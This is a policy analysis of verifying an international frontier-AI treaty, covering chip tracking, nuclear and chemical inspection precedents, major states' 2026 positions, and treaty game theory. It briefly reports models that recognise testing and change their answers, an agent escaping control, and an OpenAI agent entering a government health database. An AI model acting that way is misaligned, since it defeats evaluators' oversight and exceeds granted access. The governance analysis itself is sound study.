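Checks can also harm the state that accepts them. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and propose that agencies limit it to large-scale computing and vet the devices thoroughly. Governments will also worry about physical attack, because an enemy could use a register of data centres to choose targets. Iran accused the IAEA of helping Israel and the United States to attack it in June 2025. Grossi "vigorously" rejected the charge, according to Massoud (2025) in *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*. Such a charge, true or not, gives a government a reason to keep inspectors out.

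### Reports from staff

Large data centres are hard to run in secret because so many people help to build and operate them. Scher and colleagues list researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers among those who might have relevant information. An agency could give these people a confidential way to report and protect them from retaliation, and it could interview staff at declared sites. If someone reported an unlisted building or a run missing from the register, inspectors would then look for physical evidence.

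These methods are available now and have worked before. For example, whistleblowers exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). But Baker and colleagues rate the reliability of whistleblowing as unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward, because states would sign a strict agreement only if concern about AI was already widespread. Whistleblowers seem less likely to come forward in a country that joined under pressure, or where they could not protect their families.

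### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

| Tool | In nuclear safeguards | For AI | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory lists | Itemised nuclear material | Chips and other hardware at each data centre | Possible now, but no agency can demand them |
| Seals and cameras | Show whether anyone has moved material | Show whether anyone has moved or opened hardware | Available now |
| Inspections | Inspectors count and sample material | Inspectors count chips and examine records | Available now |
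| Supply tracking | Follows material and equipment | Follows chips from factory to data centre | Trade data now; a full chip registry soon |
| Public information | IAEA database, updated twice a day | Database of model releases, patents and shipments | Researchers could start one now |
| Measurement | Quantity and enrichment of uranium | Tests of what a model can do | Tests exist but cannot prove that a capability is absent |

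Tools for tracking physical objects work well for AI chips. A chip is in some ways easier to track than uranium, which can be a gas or a powder, because a manufacturer can give each chip its own number. Ansari argues that an agency should apply the IAEA's standard, under which locks need not be perfect as long as interference leaves traces that inspectors can find.

Inspectors cannot measure an AI model's capabilities as reliably as they can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample in a laboratory. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that tests of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some recent models also recognise when someone is testing them and change their answers. Inspectors would therefore have firmer evidence under a treaty that restricts chips and training runs than under one that restricts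 capabilities, even though capabilities are what governments worry about.

The other big difference from nuclear material is that a model can be copied. Removing uranium from a store leaves the store short, but copying a model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, leaves nothing missing. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes at a common level of precision, which fits on one portable drive. Inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after it ends may find every chip in place and still have no way of knowing how many copies exist. An agency would have to catch the run while it was under way, or make sure beforehand that nobody could take the weights out of the building.

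### From a finding to a sanction

If inspectors found undeclared chips or a training run above the limit, they would report this to a council of member states, which would decide whether it was a breach. The host state might claim a clerical error or refuse a further visit. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat the refusal itself as a violation, so that the council wouldn't have to prove what was happening at the site. The council could then suspend the state's privileges, ask members to impose sanctions, or refer the case to the UN Security Council. All this is possible with existing law and diplomacy, and the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies have used most of these steps, with mixed results.

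**Iran.** After the whistleblowers' disclosures, the IAEA inspected Iran's sites, found violations and reported them to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The sanctions led to negotiations and a 2015 deal, under which Iran limited its nuclear work and accepted extensive inspections. The deal took effect in 2016, but the United States left it in 2018. In June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites the same month. The inspectors withdrew, and some returned later that year to undamaged sites. Since February 2026 they have been able to inspect only the Bushehr power plant, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

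The IAEA says it can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% needed for a bomb, and nobody outside Iran has verified where it is for about 18 months. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. Iran, Russia and China say full inspections can resume only when the attacks and threats stop. When the Council took up the matter in October, Russia and China voted against the agenda and lost eleven to two. They could not veto that procedural vote, but they could veto new sanctions.

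In 1992 the IAEA's samples showed that North Korea had not declared all its plutonium. North Korea used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the country's first nuclear test in October 2006, 14 years after inspectors had detected the problem. North Korea has kept its weapons.

**Syria.** Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under Western pressure and declared 26 sites. The OPCW verified the destruction of the declared stockpile by 2014, but Assad's forces went on using chemical weapons. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council and in 2017 vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had named those responsible for attacks. A majority of the OPCW's members responded in 2018 by giving the organisation the power to name the perpetrators itself.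 In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty that i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* describes as largely symbolic.

Inspectors got full access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at sites that Assad's government had never declared. According to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), the OPCW suspects about 100 undeclared sites in all. An AI agency could miss hidden chips in the same way, because inspectors can thoroughly check what a state declares and still miss much of what it has. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that late payments by member states, particularly the United States, may force the OPCW to curtail its work in Syria.

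The British government accuses Russia of using a nerve agent in England in 2018 and toxic chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine, which Russia denies. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (November 2026) endorsed a Ukrainian report on the battlefield use, said that the OPCW's staff had approved the report's methods, and called on the OPCW to identify those responsible. Wasil notes that Russia has lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council and faces American sanctions. However, Russia remains a member of the OPCW and can veto any Security Council measure against itself.

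Inspectors detected a good deal in these cases, but stopping the breaches depended on governments. In Iran, inspections, sanctions and negotiation together restrained the nuclear programme for a few years. Otherwise, consequences came late or had little effect. A delay of several years does less harm when a state has to enrich uranium and build a bomb than when a company can finish a training run in three months.

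The veto makes this worse for AI, because the United States and China both have one. Referring either of them to the Security Council would lead to a debate at most. An AI treaty would need consequences that its members could impose by their own vote, as the OPCW's members did with Syria. The treaty could also reverse the effect of the veto. Under the 2015 deal, UN sanctions on Iran would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so no member could use a veto to stop their return. Britain, France and Germany used that procedure in 2025, though Russia and China rejected the outcome as invalid.

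Hardware might allow a faster response. Engineers could design chips that slow down or stop unless an authority regularly renews a digital licence, and members could withhold the licence after a breach, which they could not do with a centrifuge. But the technique still needs years of development, and Ansari considers the political obstacle greater, because whoever controlled the licences could switch off another country's data centres. Requiring several governments to agree would make abuse less likely but would also bring back something like the veto. Inspectors could in principle cut the power to a monitored site instead, if the host government let them reach the switch.

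### Whether inspection could keep pace with AI

A common objection is that AI develops too fast for a treaty, because a rule may fail to cover new training methods within months of its adoption. Supporters of inspection reply that the physical side of AI changes much more slowly. Chip factories take years to build, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect production to spread beyond the few current manufacturers in the coming years. They also think secret factories for frontier chips are infeasible today. If an agency tracked every new chip from the factory, it would only need to search for hidden chips made before the treaty.

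The reply works for counting hardware, but a count is useful only while dangerous models need a lot of hardware. The secure meters that Ansari discusses would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, it will have fallen by a factor of roughly 420 to 6,600 by then. A training run that occupies 32,000 chips for three months today would need fewer than 80 for the same period. Satellites could not find a site that small, and its electricity use would not stand out, because millions of ordinary businesses each use as much.

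An agency could lower its computation thresholds as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes regular reviews by an expert panel, which would use capability tests to see how much computation a given level of performance now requires. This would keep the rule up to date, but each reduction would bring more sites under it and make hidden ones harder to find.

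How serious this is depends on the treaty's purpose. If governments want to supervise the most capable models at any given time, inspectors can keep watching the largest clusters, because frontier developers will probably keep using them. If governments want to permanently prevent anyone from having a particular capability, chip inspections can only delay its spread. The delay would be longest if tracking started soon, because each year of negotiation adds more chips that inspectors would later have to trace.

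## Which major states refuse supervision, and why

An agency's inspectors can enter a data centre only if the government there has agreed to let them in. Commentators often say that the great powers "refuse" such supervision, but they use the word for four different acts:

- A state declines to sign a declaration. It loses little by staying out, and it can sign later, perhaps after a change in the wording.
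- A state rejects an international body's authority. It objects to the supervision itself, so new wording will not help.
- A state joins a treaty but refuses inspectors. It may insist on a treaty without inspections, or turn inspectors away later, as Iran has done.
- A state withdraws from a treaty it had accepted, as North Korea did in 2003.

In AI, states have so far done only the first two, because no AI treaty gives inspectors a right of entry. Their statements are an imperfect guide to what they would do under such a treaty. A government that praises global rules might still turn inspectors away, and one that attacks the idea of a global regulator might accept inspections under a narrow deal with a rival.

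| State | Latest dated position | Act so far |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 19 November 2026: opposes "any form of globalist regulation" | Rejects an international body's authority; did not sign the Call for Control |
| China | 23 September 2026: wants a global framework based on consensus | Did not sign the Call; has made no public offer to admit inspectors |
| Russia | 23 September 2026: wants each state to set its own controls | Rejects outside authority over national controls |
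| India | 15 November 2026: joined a US-led declaration on technology and supply chains | Did not sign the Call |
| Britain | 23 September 2026: says AI's benefits depend on regulation | Was not among the Call's first signatories |
| France | 23 September 2026: wants states to write rules together at the UN | Was not among the Call's first signatories |

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

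Two days after the launch of the Call for Control, all five veto-holding members of the UN Security Council spoke about frontier AI at a meeting that France convened as the Council's president that month. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people access to knowledge they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. If the other members accepted this argument, the Council could in principle use its binding powers on AI.

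Four outside experts spoke first: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Their requests were fairly modest, and governments could meet most of them without creating a regulator. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluation and verification.

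### The United States

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the American answer. He told the UN Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He added that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He would rather have the UN help countries share best practices and build their own capacity.

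President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control superintelligence. He uses "superintelligence", or "SI", as a new name for AI in general, whereas the draft treaties use it for systems far beyond today's. On 19 November, at a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen, he again opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and said "we won't allow that to happen", as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports. In the same speech he said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

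This rejection of authority goes further than a decision to stay out. If the United States "won't allow" global regulation, it may try to stop other countries from creating an agency. It has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Prime Minister Støre of Norway, who launched the Call with Finland's President Stubb, had hoped the G20 would take up the idea.

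The United States has held this position consistently for more than a year. In August 2025 it let the General Assembly create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote. But on 24 September, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue, Kratsios told the Security Council that his government "totally rejects" international bodies' attempts to govern AI. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that Washington wanted countries to keep control of their own policies and preferred to work with like-minded nations. Kratsios repeated the rejection at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 and warned against "bureaucracies and centralised control" (SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

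The US was also reluctant under Biden. In 2024 a UN advisory body argued for a central UN role in AI governance, and an early draft of a text for that year's UN summit recognised such a role. According to the development news site Devex, the Biden administration responded with a paper that dampened those ambitions. A future president might drop Trump's talk of globalism and still resist a strong UN agency.

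At home, the administration accepts some checking. Kratsios told the Council that the administration had worked with frontier developers on testing new models and had set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of security flaws. On 29 September, less than a week after the Council met, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, but it suggests that the administration does not object to outside auditors, provided that no international body is in charge of them.

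### China

China took nearly the opposite position in the Council. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted governments to agree as soon as possible on a global framework with technical standards, emergency measures and institutions to protect international peace, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), a Russian report based on Politico's coverage. FinanzNachrichten's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* also quotes him as saying that technology giants should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public".

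However, Fu asked for a framework based on consensus, which would let any single member block a decision. China could therefore fully support the framework and still stop it from ordering inspections in China. China also stayed out of the Call for Control, even though the Call's request to explore a new institution resembles what Fu asked for two days later. Beijing may have cared more about who sponsored the text than about its content.

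China has meanwhile founded its own organisation. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping said at that year's APEC summit that it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community" (Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The organisation will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to ensure AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

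Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions no inspectors, no penalties and no procedure for making binding rules. China's membership therefore doesn't show that China would accept supervision. None of the other founders that Xinhua names has a leading frontier developer, so even a strict organisation with these members would have little to supervise outside China.

The organisation could still acquire stronger powers. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, argues that the organisation should monitor compliance and set binding safety standards for high-risk uses of AI. He would start with a framework convention, add protocols as states agreed to them, and leave military AI to separate treaties. His proposal, published a week after the signing, is not Chinese policy, but it shows that a Chinese academic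 can publicly recommend an organisation with powers like the IAEA's.

Beijing reacts differently to proposals for a slowdown. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay that called for slower AI development worldwide and for continued American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded two days later by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Because the essay combined the two proposals, it is hard to tell whether China would also reject a slowdown that treated both countries equally.

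Chinese officials have not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into the country's data centres. *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian report from Vesti.bg, concludes that Beijing is not yet inclined to accept outside limits on development. China regulates AI more tightly at home than the United States does, with rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content. Neither government has agreed to let an outside body enforce AI regulation.

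### Russia, India, Britain and France

Russia is closer to the American position than its membership of the Shanghai organisation might suggest. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Xinhua report on the Security Council meeting (尚 and 谭, 2026), quotes Russia's deputy ambassador as saying that people must keep control of AI but that each state should decide on its own controls. He wanted any international dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Russia matters less than the United States or China as an AI developer, but it could veto any penalty in the Security Council.

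India did not sign the Call for Control either. The Indian Express column *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* argues that India is well placed to broaden the Call's support because it has working relations with both Washington and the developing world. On 15 November India joined the United States and eight other countries in the San Francisco Declaration, which promotes cooperation on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. Britain signed it too, as did Australia and Singapore, which had both signed the Call. Governments can evidently support both the Call and American-led cooperation, and India's absence from the Call is only weak evidence that it would reject an agency.

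Britain and France show even more clearly why a missing signature can mislead. In the Council, Britain's foreign secretary said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and that people will get the full benefits of AI only if it is regulated. France's foreign minister urged states to write rules together at the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. This was more than most of the Call's signatories had publicly asked of the UN. In November, France's president launched his own declaration.

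### Reasons for refusing, and what a different design could change

American officials mostly appeal to sovereignty. CNews reports that Kratsios urged countries to keep national control over AI instead of passing responsibility to international organisations. Certifying whole countries would meet part of this objection, because national regulators would supervise the companies under national law. Aviation rules are even less intrusive. According to Huang, a state that departs from a standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization only has to notify the organisation. He argues that this openness has led states to comply without sanctions. But a notification rule would not stop a dangerous training run if a government was willing to report its departure.

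The United States has accepted foreign inspectors when it could inspect the other side in return. New START, its nuclear arms treaty with Russia, gave each side the right to inspect the other's bases until it expired in February 2026. A similar treaty with China on AI might therefore meet less resistance than a global agency, although an administration that wants no limits on AI would have no reason to negotiate one.

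Military secrecy is probably one reason for refusal, although no government cited it in the reports of the Council meeting. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the broadcaster VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. A treaty could exempt military AI, as the UN's Panel and Dialogue do and as Huang proposes. Defence ministries would welcome the exemption, but the same chips can train a civilian model one month and a military one the next. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the line between civilian and military uses is blurring (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Meters that could confirm the size of a training run without exposing its content would be a better solution, but reliable ones are still years away.

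Fear of losing the AI race is probably the hardest reason to overcome. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, and he has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The fear is partly that one side would slow down while the other carried on. A treaty could address that part of the fear by binding both countries on the same day and checking them in the same way.

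That would not help a government whose aim is to stay ahead. The United States has five times China's share of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so an equal limit on training runs would restrict the Americans more and give Chinese developers time to catch up. A limit that preserved the American lead would be unacceptable to China for the same reason. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the Chinese side of the problem to the Associated Press. If Washington wants cooperation on safety while it restricts China's access to advanced chips, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The two governments could trade limits on training for access to chips, but only if the United States gave up some of its advantage. They would have to agree on that themselves, because no agency design could settle it.

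Governments could put the agency outside the UN to address distrust of that body, but this may not overcome American objections. President Stubb of Finland has left the option open, and OpenAI has suggested a body led by the United States. But Kratsios told the Council that dialogue must not become global governance "in this forum and in others", and the American request to the G20 fits that broader objection. Moving the agency would also create trouble with China. Fu warned against a "petty us-versus-them clique" in technology, so he would be unlikely to welcome an American-led agency, and Washington would be at least as unlikely to accept one run from Shanghai.

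An agency's voting rules may matter more than its location. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the few things they agreed on included reforming the UN and curbing the reach of the International Criminal Court, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. None of the three countries has joined the court, which can sometimes prosecute citizens of non-members. If these governments particularly dislike bodies that can act against them without their consent, they are unlikely to accept the ISIA treaty's proposal to decide on inspections by majority vote. They would more readily accept a council that needed American and Chinese approval, but either country could then shield its own companies.

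China and many poorer countries also suspect that safety rules would protect those already in the lead. Fu accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge, and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. The Indian Express column notes a similar suspicion about companies, whose leaders may favour rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. The regulator's design could ease much of this suspicion. A high compute threshold would spare small developers, and Huang proposes a shared pool of computing power and a fund for technology transfer, paid for by advanced member states. The pool and fund might win over countries that have few chips, but they would do less for China unless the United States also eased its export controls. They would also give the United States another reason to stay out, since it would be expected to pay much of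 the cost.

Kratsios also argued that "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Governments could address this by starting with joint testing and agreeing on limits once they knew more. The argument seems secondary to sovereignty and the race with China, because the United States also objected to the Scientific Panel, whose job is to improve governments' understanding. A carefully designed regulator could partly protect sovereignty, but it could not let both the United States and China lead in AI.

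### What the United States and China have agreed

Two days after Kratsios spoke in the Council, the White House published the results of Xi's state visit to Washington. The two governments had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They had also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Kratsios then wrote on X that the United States supports dialogue, but repeated that it must not lead to global governance.

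Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the summit, gave more detail about the plans on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The channel would let each government alert the other to serious incidents, and the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But he warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences and said their interests would not always coincide.

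The third piece of evidence is weaker. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement covers every decision to fire a weapon or only the largest ones, or whether "involved" means more than approving a machine's recommendation. Liao supports the idea but says that it needs to define clearly which decisions humans must make.

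These arrangements matter because they involve the two countries with most of the world's AI computing power, and because the two governments made them while openly competing. A warning that an AI agent has escaped control could keep the other side from mistaking the agent's actions for a deliberate attack. Exchanges about testing might also give the two countries the common vocabulary they would need for any later treaty.

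As published, however, the arrangements do not limit the size of training runs or the number of chips. They give nobody the right to inspect a data centre or examine a model, and they include no independent body or penalties. The White House has not said what counts as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other, so a government could stay silent about an embarrassing failure without clearly breaking its word. The channel also excludes other countries. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database in June, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have given Australia any warning of this.

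## What a treaty can achieve when a major state stays out

If the United States or China refuses to join a treaty on frontier AI, other governments can still sign one. Its value would depend on whether the members kept to it while a large competitor stayed out, and on whether their restraint reduced the danger if that competitor kept developing frontier AI. Economists have studied both problems for decades, mostly in work on pollution.

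Nobody can force a state into a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given what the others would do if it left. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how many states such an agreement can include.

### How many states an agreement can hold

This example uses invented numbers but follows Barrett's reasoning. Ten equal states face a shared danger, and each can act to reduce it, for example by imposing safety rules on its AI developers. A state that acts gives up 5, and each act gives every state a benefit of 2, including those that do nothing. A state that acts alone therefore has a net loss of 3. If all ten act, each receives 20 and gives up 5, for a net gain of 15.

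Suppose three states sign an agreement to act. Each receives 6 and gives up 5, for a net gain of 1. If one left, the other two would each lose 1 by carrying on, so they would stop. Everyone would then end up with 0, so no member wants to leave.

In a group of four, each member gains 3. If one leaves, the remaining three still gain 1 each by acting, so they continue. The state that left now gains 6 without acting, compared with 3 as a member. The group of four therefore shrinks to three, and any larger group eventually does too. In Barrett's model, the stable size is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here the cost divided by the benefit is 5/2 = 2.5, so the stable size is three.

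| States that act (illustrative numbers) | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 45 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 60 |
| 10 | 15 | – | 150 |

The stable agreement produces 45 of a possible 150, and most of that goes to the seven states that did not sign. Every state would like an agreement to exist but would prefer that other states join it.

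The members of a full agreement could not credibly threaten to stop acting if one of the ten left, because the other nine would still gain 13 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. Barrett counts a punishment as credible only if the states that have to carry it out would not prefer, as a group, to forgive the offender. He finds that the same limit applies when states deal with each other repeatedly, provided an act is worth as much to states that act as to those that don't, as it is here.

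He also found, more discouragingly, that large agreements hold together best when there is little to gain from them. If acting cost 19 instead of 5, all ten states could sustain a full agreement, because if one left, the other nine would lose by continuing to act, so they would stop. But the agreement would then be worth only 10 in total, or 1 per state.

Barrett also distinguishes cheating on a treaty from staying out of it. In one version of his model, every state obeys any treaty it has joined. Even so, when benefits work as they do in this example, the stable group is no larger than before. An agency with excellent inspectors would therefore still have to give states a reason to join.

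The model treats all states as equal. Barrett acknowledges that this is unrealistic, and states are very unequal in AI. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he argues that inequality can help. A country may pay for a shared benefit alone if it gains more than the full cost, and richer countries can compensate others for taking part. But inequality also makes a treaty's value depend on which states join. A treaty among three states with few chips would achieve much less than the example suggests.

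### Penalties and clubs

A state that leaves the full agreement of ten avoids its cost of 5 but loses the benefit of 2 from its own action, so it gains 3. If the other members impose a penalty of more than 3 on any state outside the agreement, a state that leaves is worse off, and full membership becomes stable.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed a club of countries that would adopt a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 world regions. No region joined without a tariff, but at carbon prices of $12.50 and $25 a tonne, all or most regions joined even with very low tariffs.

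His example of the United States shows how strongly a tariff can change a country's interests. It assumes a carbon price of $25 and a club that includes the other high-income countries. The United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club if non-members faced no penalty, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside if they faced a 4% tariff.

In Nordhaus's model, a country that imposes a small tariff gains from it, because its foreign suppliers absorb part of the cost. Most other sanctions lack this advantage. Refusing to sell AI chips, for example, loses the seller a customer. Members of an AI club would therefore have to decide how much they were willing to lose by penalizing a holdout. In the ten-state example, each member would gain 2 if a holdout came back, so a member that lost more than 2 by imposing the penalty would be worse off even if it worked.

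The penalty also grows with the number of members. Suppose each member can impose a penalty of 0.5 on an outsider. Nine members can then impose 4.5, which is enough to keep a tenth state in, but three can impose only 1.5, which is not enough to attract a fourth. A state gains by joining only when at least seven others are already members. Such a club could last with ten members but fail to grow from three, so it would need a large or powerful group of founders.

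More recent research supports this. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) found that a club could attract every country even if non-members could retaliate, which Nordhaus had ruled out. The highest carbon tax that kept every country in depended on the founders. With the European Union and the United States as founders, it was $53 a tonne, which cut global emissions by 18.6%. With China as a third founder, it was $89 a tonne, which cut them by 28%.

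Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also tested a simpler measure, a border tax on the carbon content of imports. It achieved only 3.4% of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would, partly because it does not apply to goods that a country produces for its own use. Import rules for AI products would have the same gap, because they would not cover a model that a government or company trained for use at home.

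A club has much less power over a holdout that controls the market or the chips, because the holdout can use the same method in reverse, offering chips, cloud services or market access only to states that stay out of the treaty. If each member lost 2 as a result, the club's own penalty would have to exceed 5 instead of 3. The United States could set such a condition more easily than any other country, because of Nvidia and the large American cloud companies.

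A club without the United States would have some leverage if it included the Netherlands and Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based, because their governments could together cut off new supplies of chips. But the chips already in American data centres would keep working, and Taiwan seems very unlikely to join because it relies on American weapons for its defence.

If China stayed out, the members would probably include the countries that control the supply of chips. But the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it can't use those restrictions as a new threat.

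### Wide membership or strict rules

Each state weighs the rules against the penalty for staying out, so stricter rules need larger penalties. In Nordhaus's model, if every region joined, a carbon price of $100 would cut emissions by 72% and a price of $50 would cut them by 36%. But not every region joined at $100, even with a 10% tariff, the highest he tested. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target did, because so many regions preferred to pay the tariff. Bourany (2024) likewise concludes that a climate club can attract more countries only by lowering its carbon tax.

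The same would probably be true of AI. Most governments could accept a duty to report serious incidents, since reporting is a small burden. The MIRI draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would force leading developers to give up their main product line, so only a very large penalty or a widespread fear of catastrophe would keep their governments in the treaty.

Weak rules can be useful if members can tighten them later. But if a danger has a threshold, rules too weak to prevent crossing it may achieve almost nothing. Climate researchers have studied this problem in laboratory games, where groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe without knowing exactly how much was enough. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that groups may not cooperate reliably until the uncertainty falls to between 10% and 30%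 of the threshold. The uncertainty for AI is far larger.

### When one careless developer can undo the rest

In the ten-state example, each state's action adds to the total, so three participants are better than none. Some AI risks work this way. If half of all developers stop their models from helping with fraud, criminals have fewer models to choose from.

Other risks may depend on the least careful developer. If a single uncontrolled model could cause a global catastrophe, caution everywhere else would not prevent it. In his 2006 chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett describes "weakest link" goods, such as disease eradication, which every country must help to provide. He warns that a treaty may be the wrong instrument for them, because it cannot guarantee that everyone takes part. In a 2016 post on safe AI, the research group AI Impacts uses similar categories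 and classifies nuclear non-proliferation as "mutual restraint", which countries provide by not doing something that many of them have strong reasons to do.

Because few countries can build frontier models, an agreement among them should be easier to negotiate, but each of them is indispensable.

In the next example, which also uses invented numbers, two leading states each choose between restraint and racing. In each pair of figures, the first is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

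| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 7, 7 | −5, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |

Both do best if both hold back. If A is sure that B will hold back, A prefers restraint too, because 7 is more than 5. If A is sure that B will race, A prefers to race, because 0 is more than −5. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will restrain itself. A then expects:

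- 7*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 5, from restraint
- 5*p* from racing

Restraint is better when 12*p* − 5 is greater than 5*p*, that is, when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. B faces the same calculation. A government that considers its rival 60% likely to hold back expects 2.2 from restraint and 3 from racing, so it races. Two governments can therefore end up in a race even though both would prefer that neither raced.

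Verification can change this by raising *p*. Suppose A starts with *p* at 50%, and inspectors would catch 80% of secret races and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, *p* rises to 83% and restraint becomes A's better choice. If they would catch only half of secret races, a clean report raises *p* to just 67%, which is too low. With these numbers, inspectors would need to catch at least 60% of secret races.

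Early detection also limits the harm from being deceived. If A could discover the race soon enough to lose 2 instead of 5, it would need to be only 50% confident in B. Both governments should see the results of monitoring, because A also has to know that B is reassured. This is an advantage of joint inspections over spy satellites, which can reassure only their owners.

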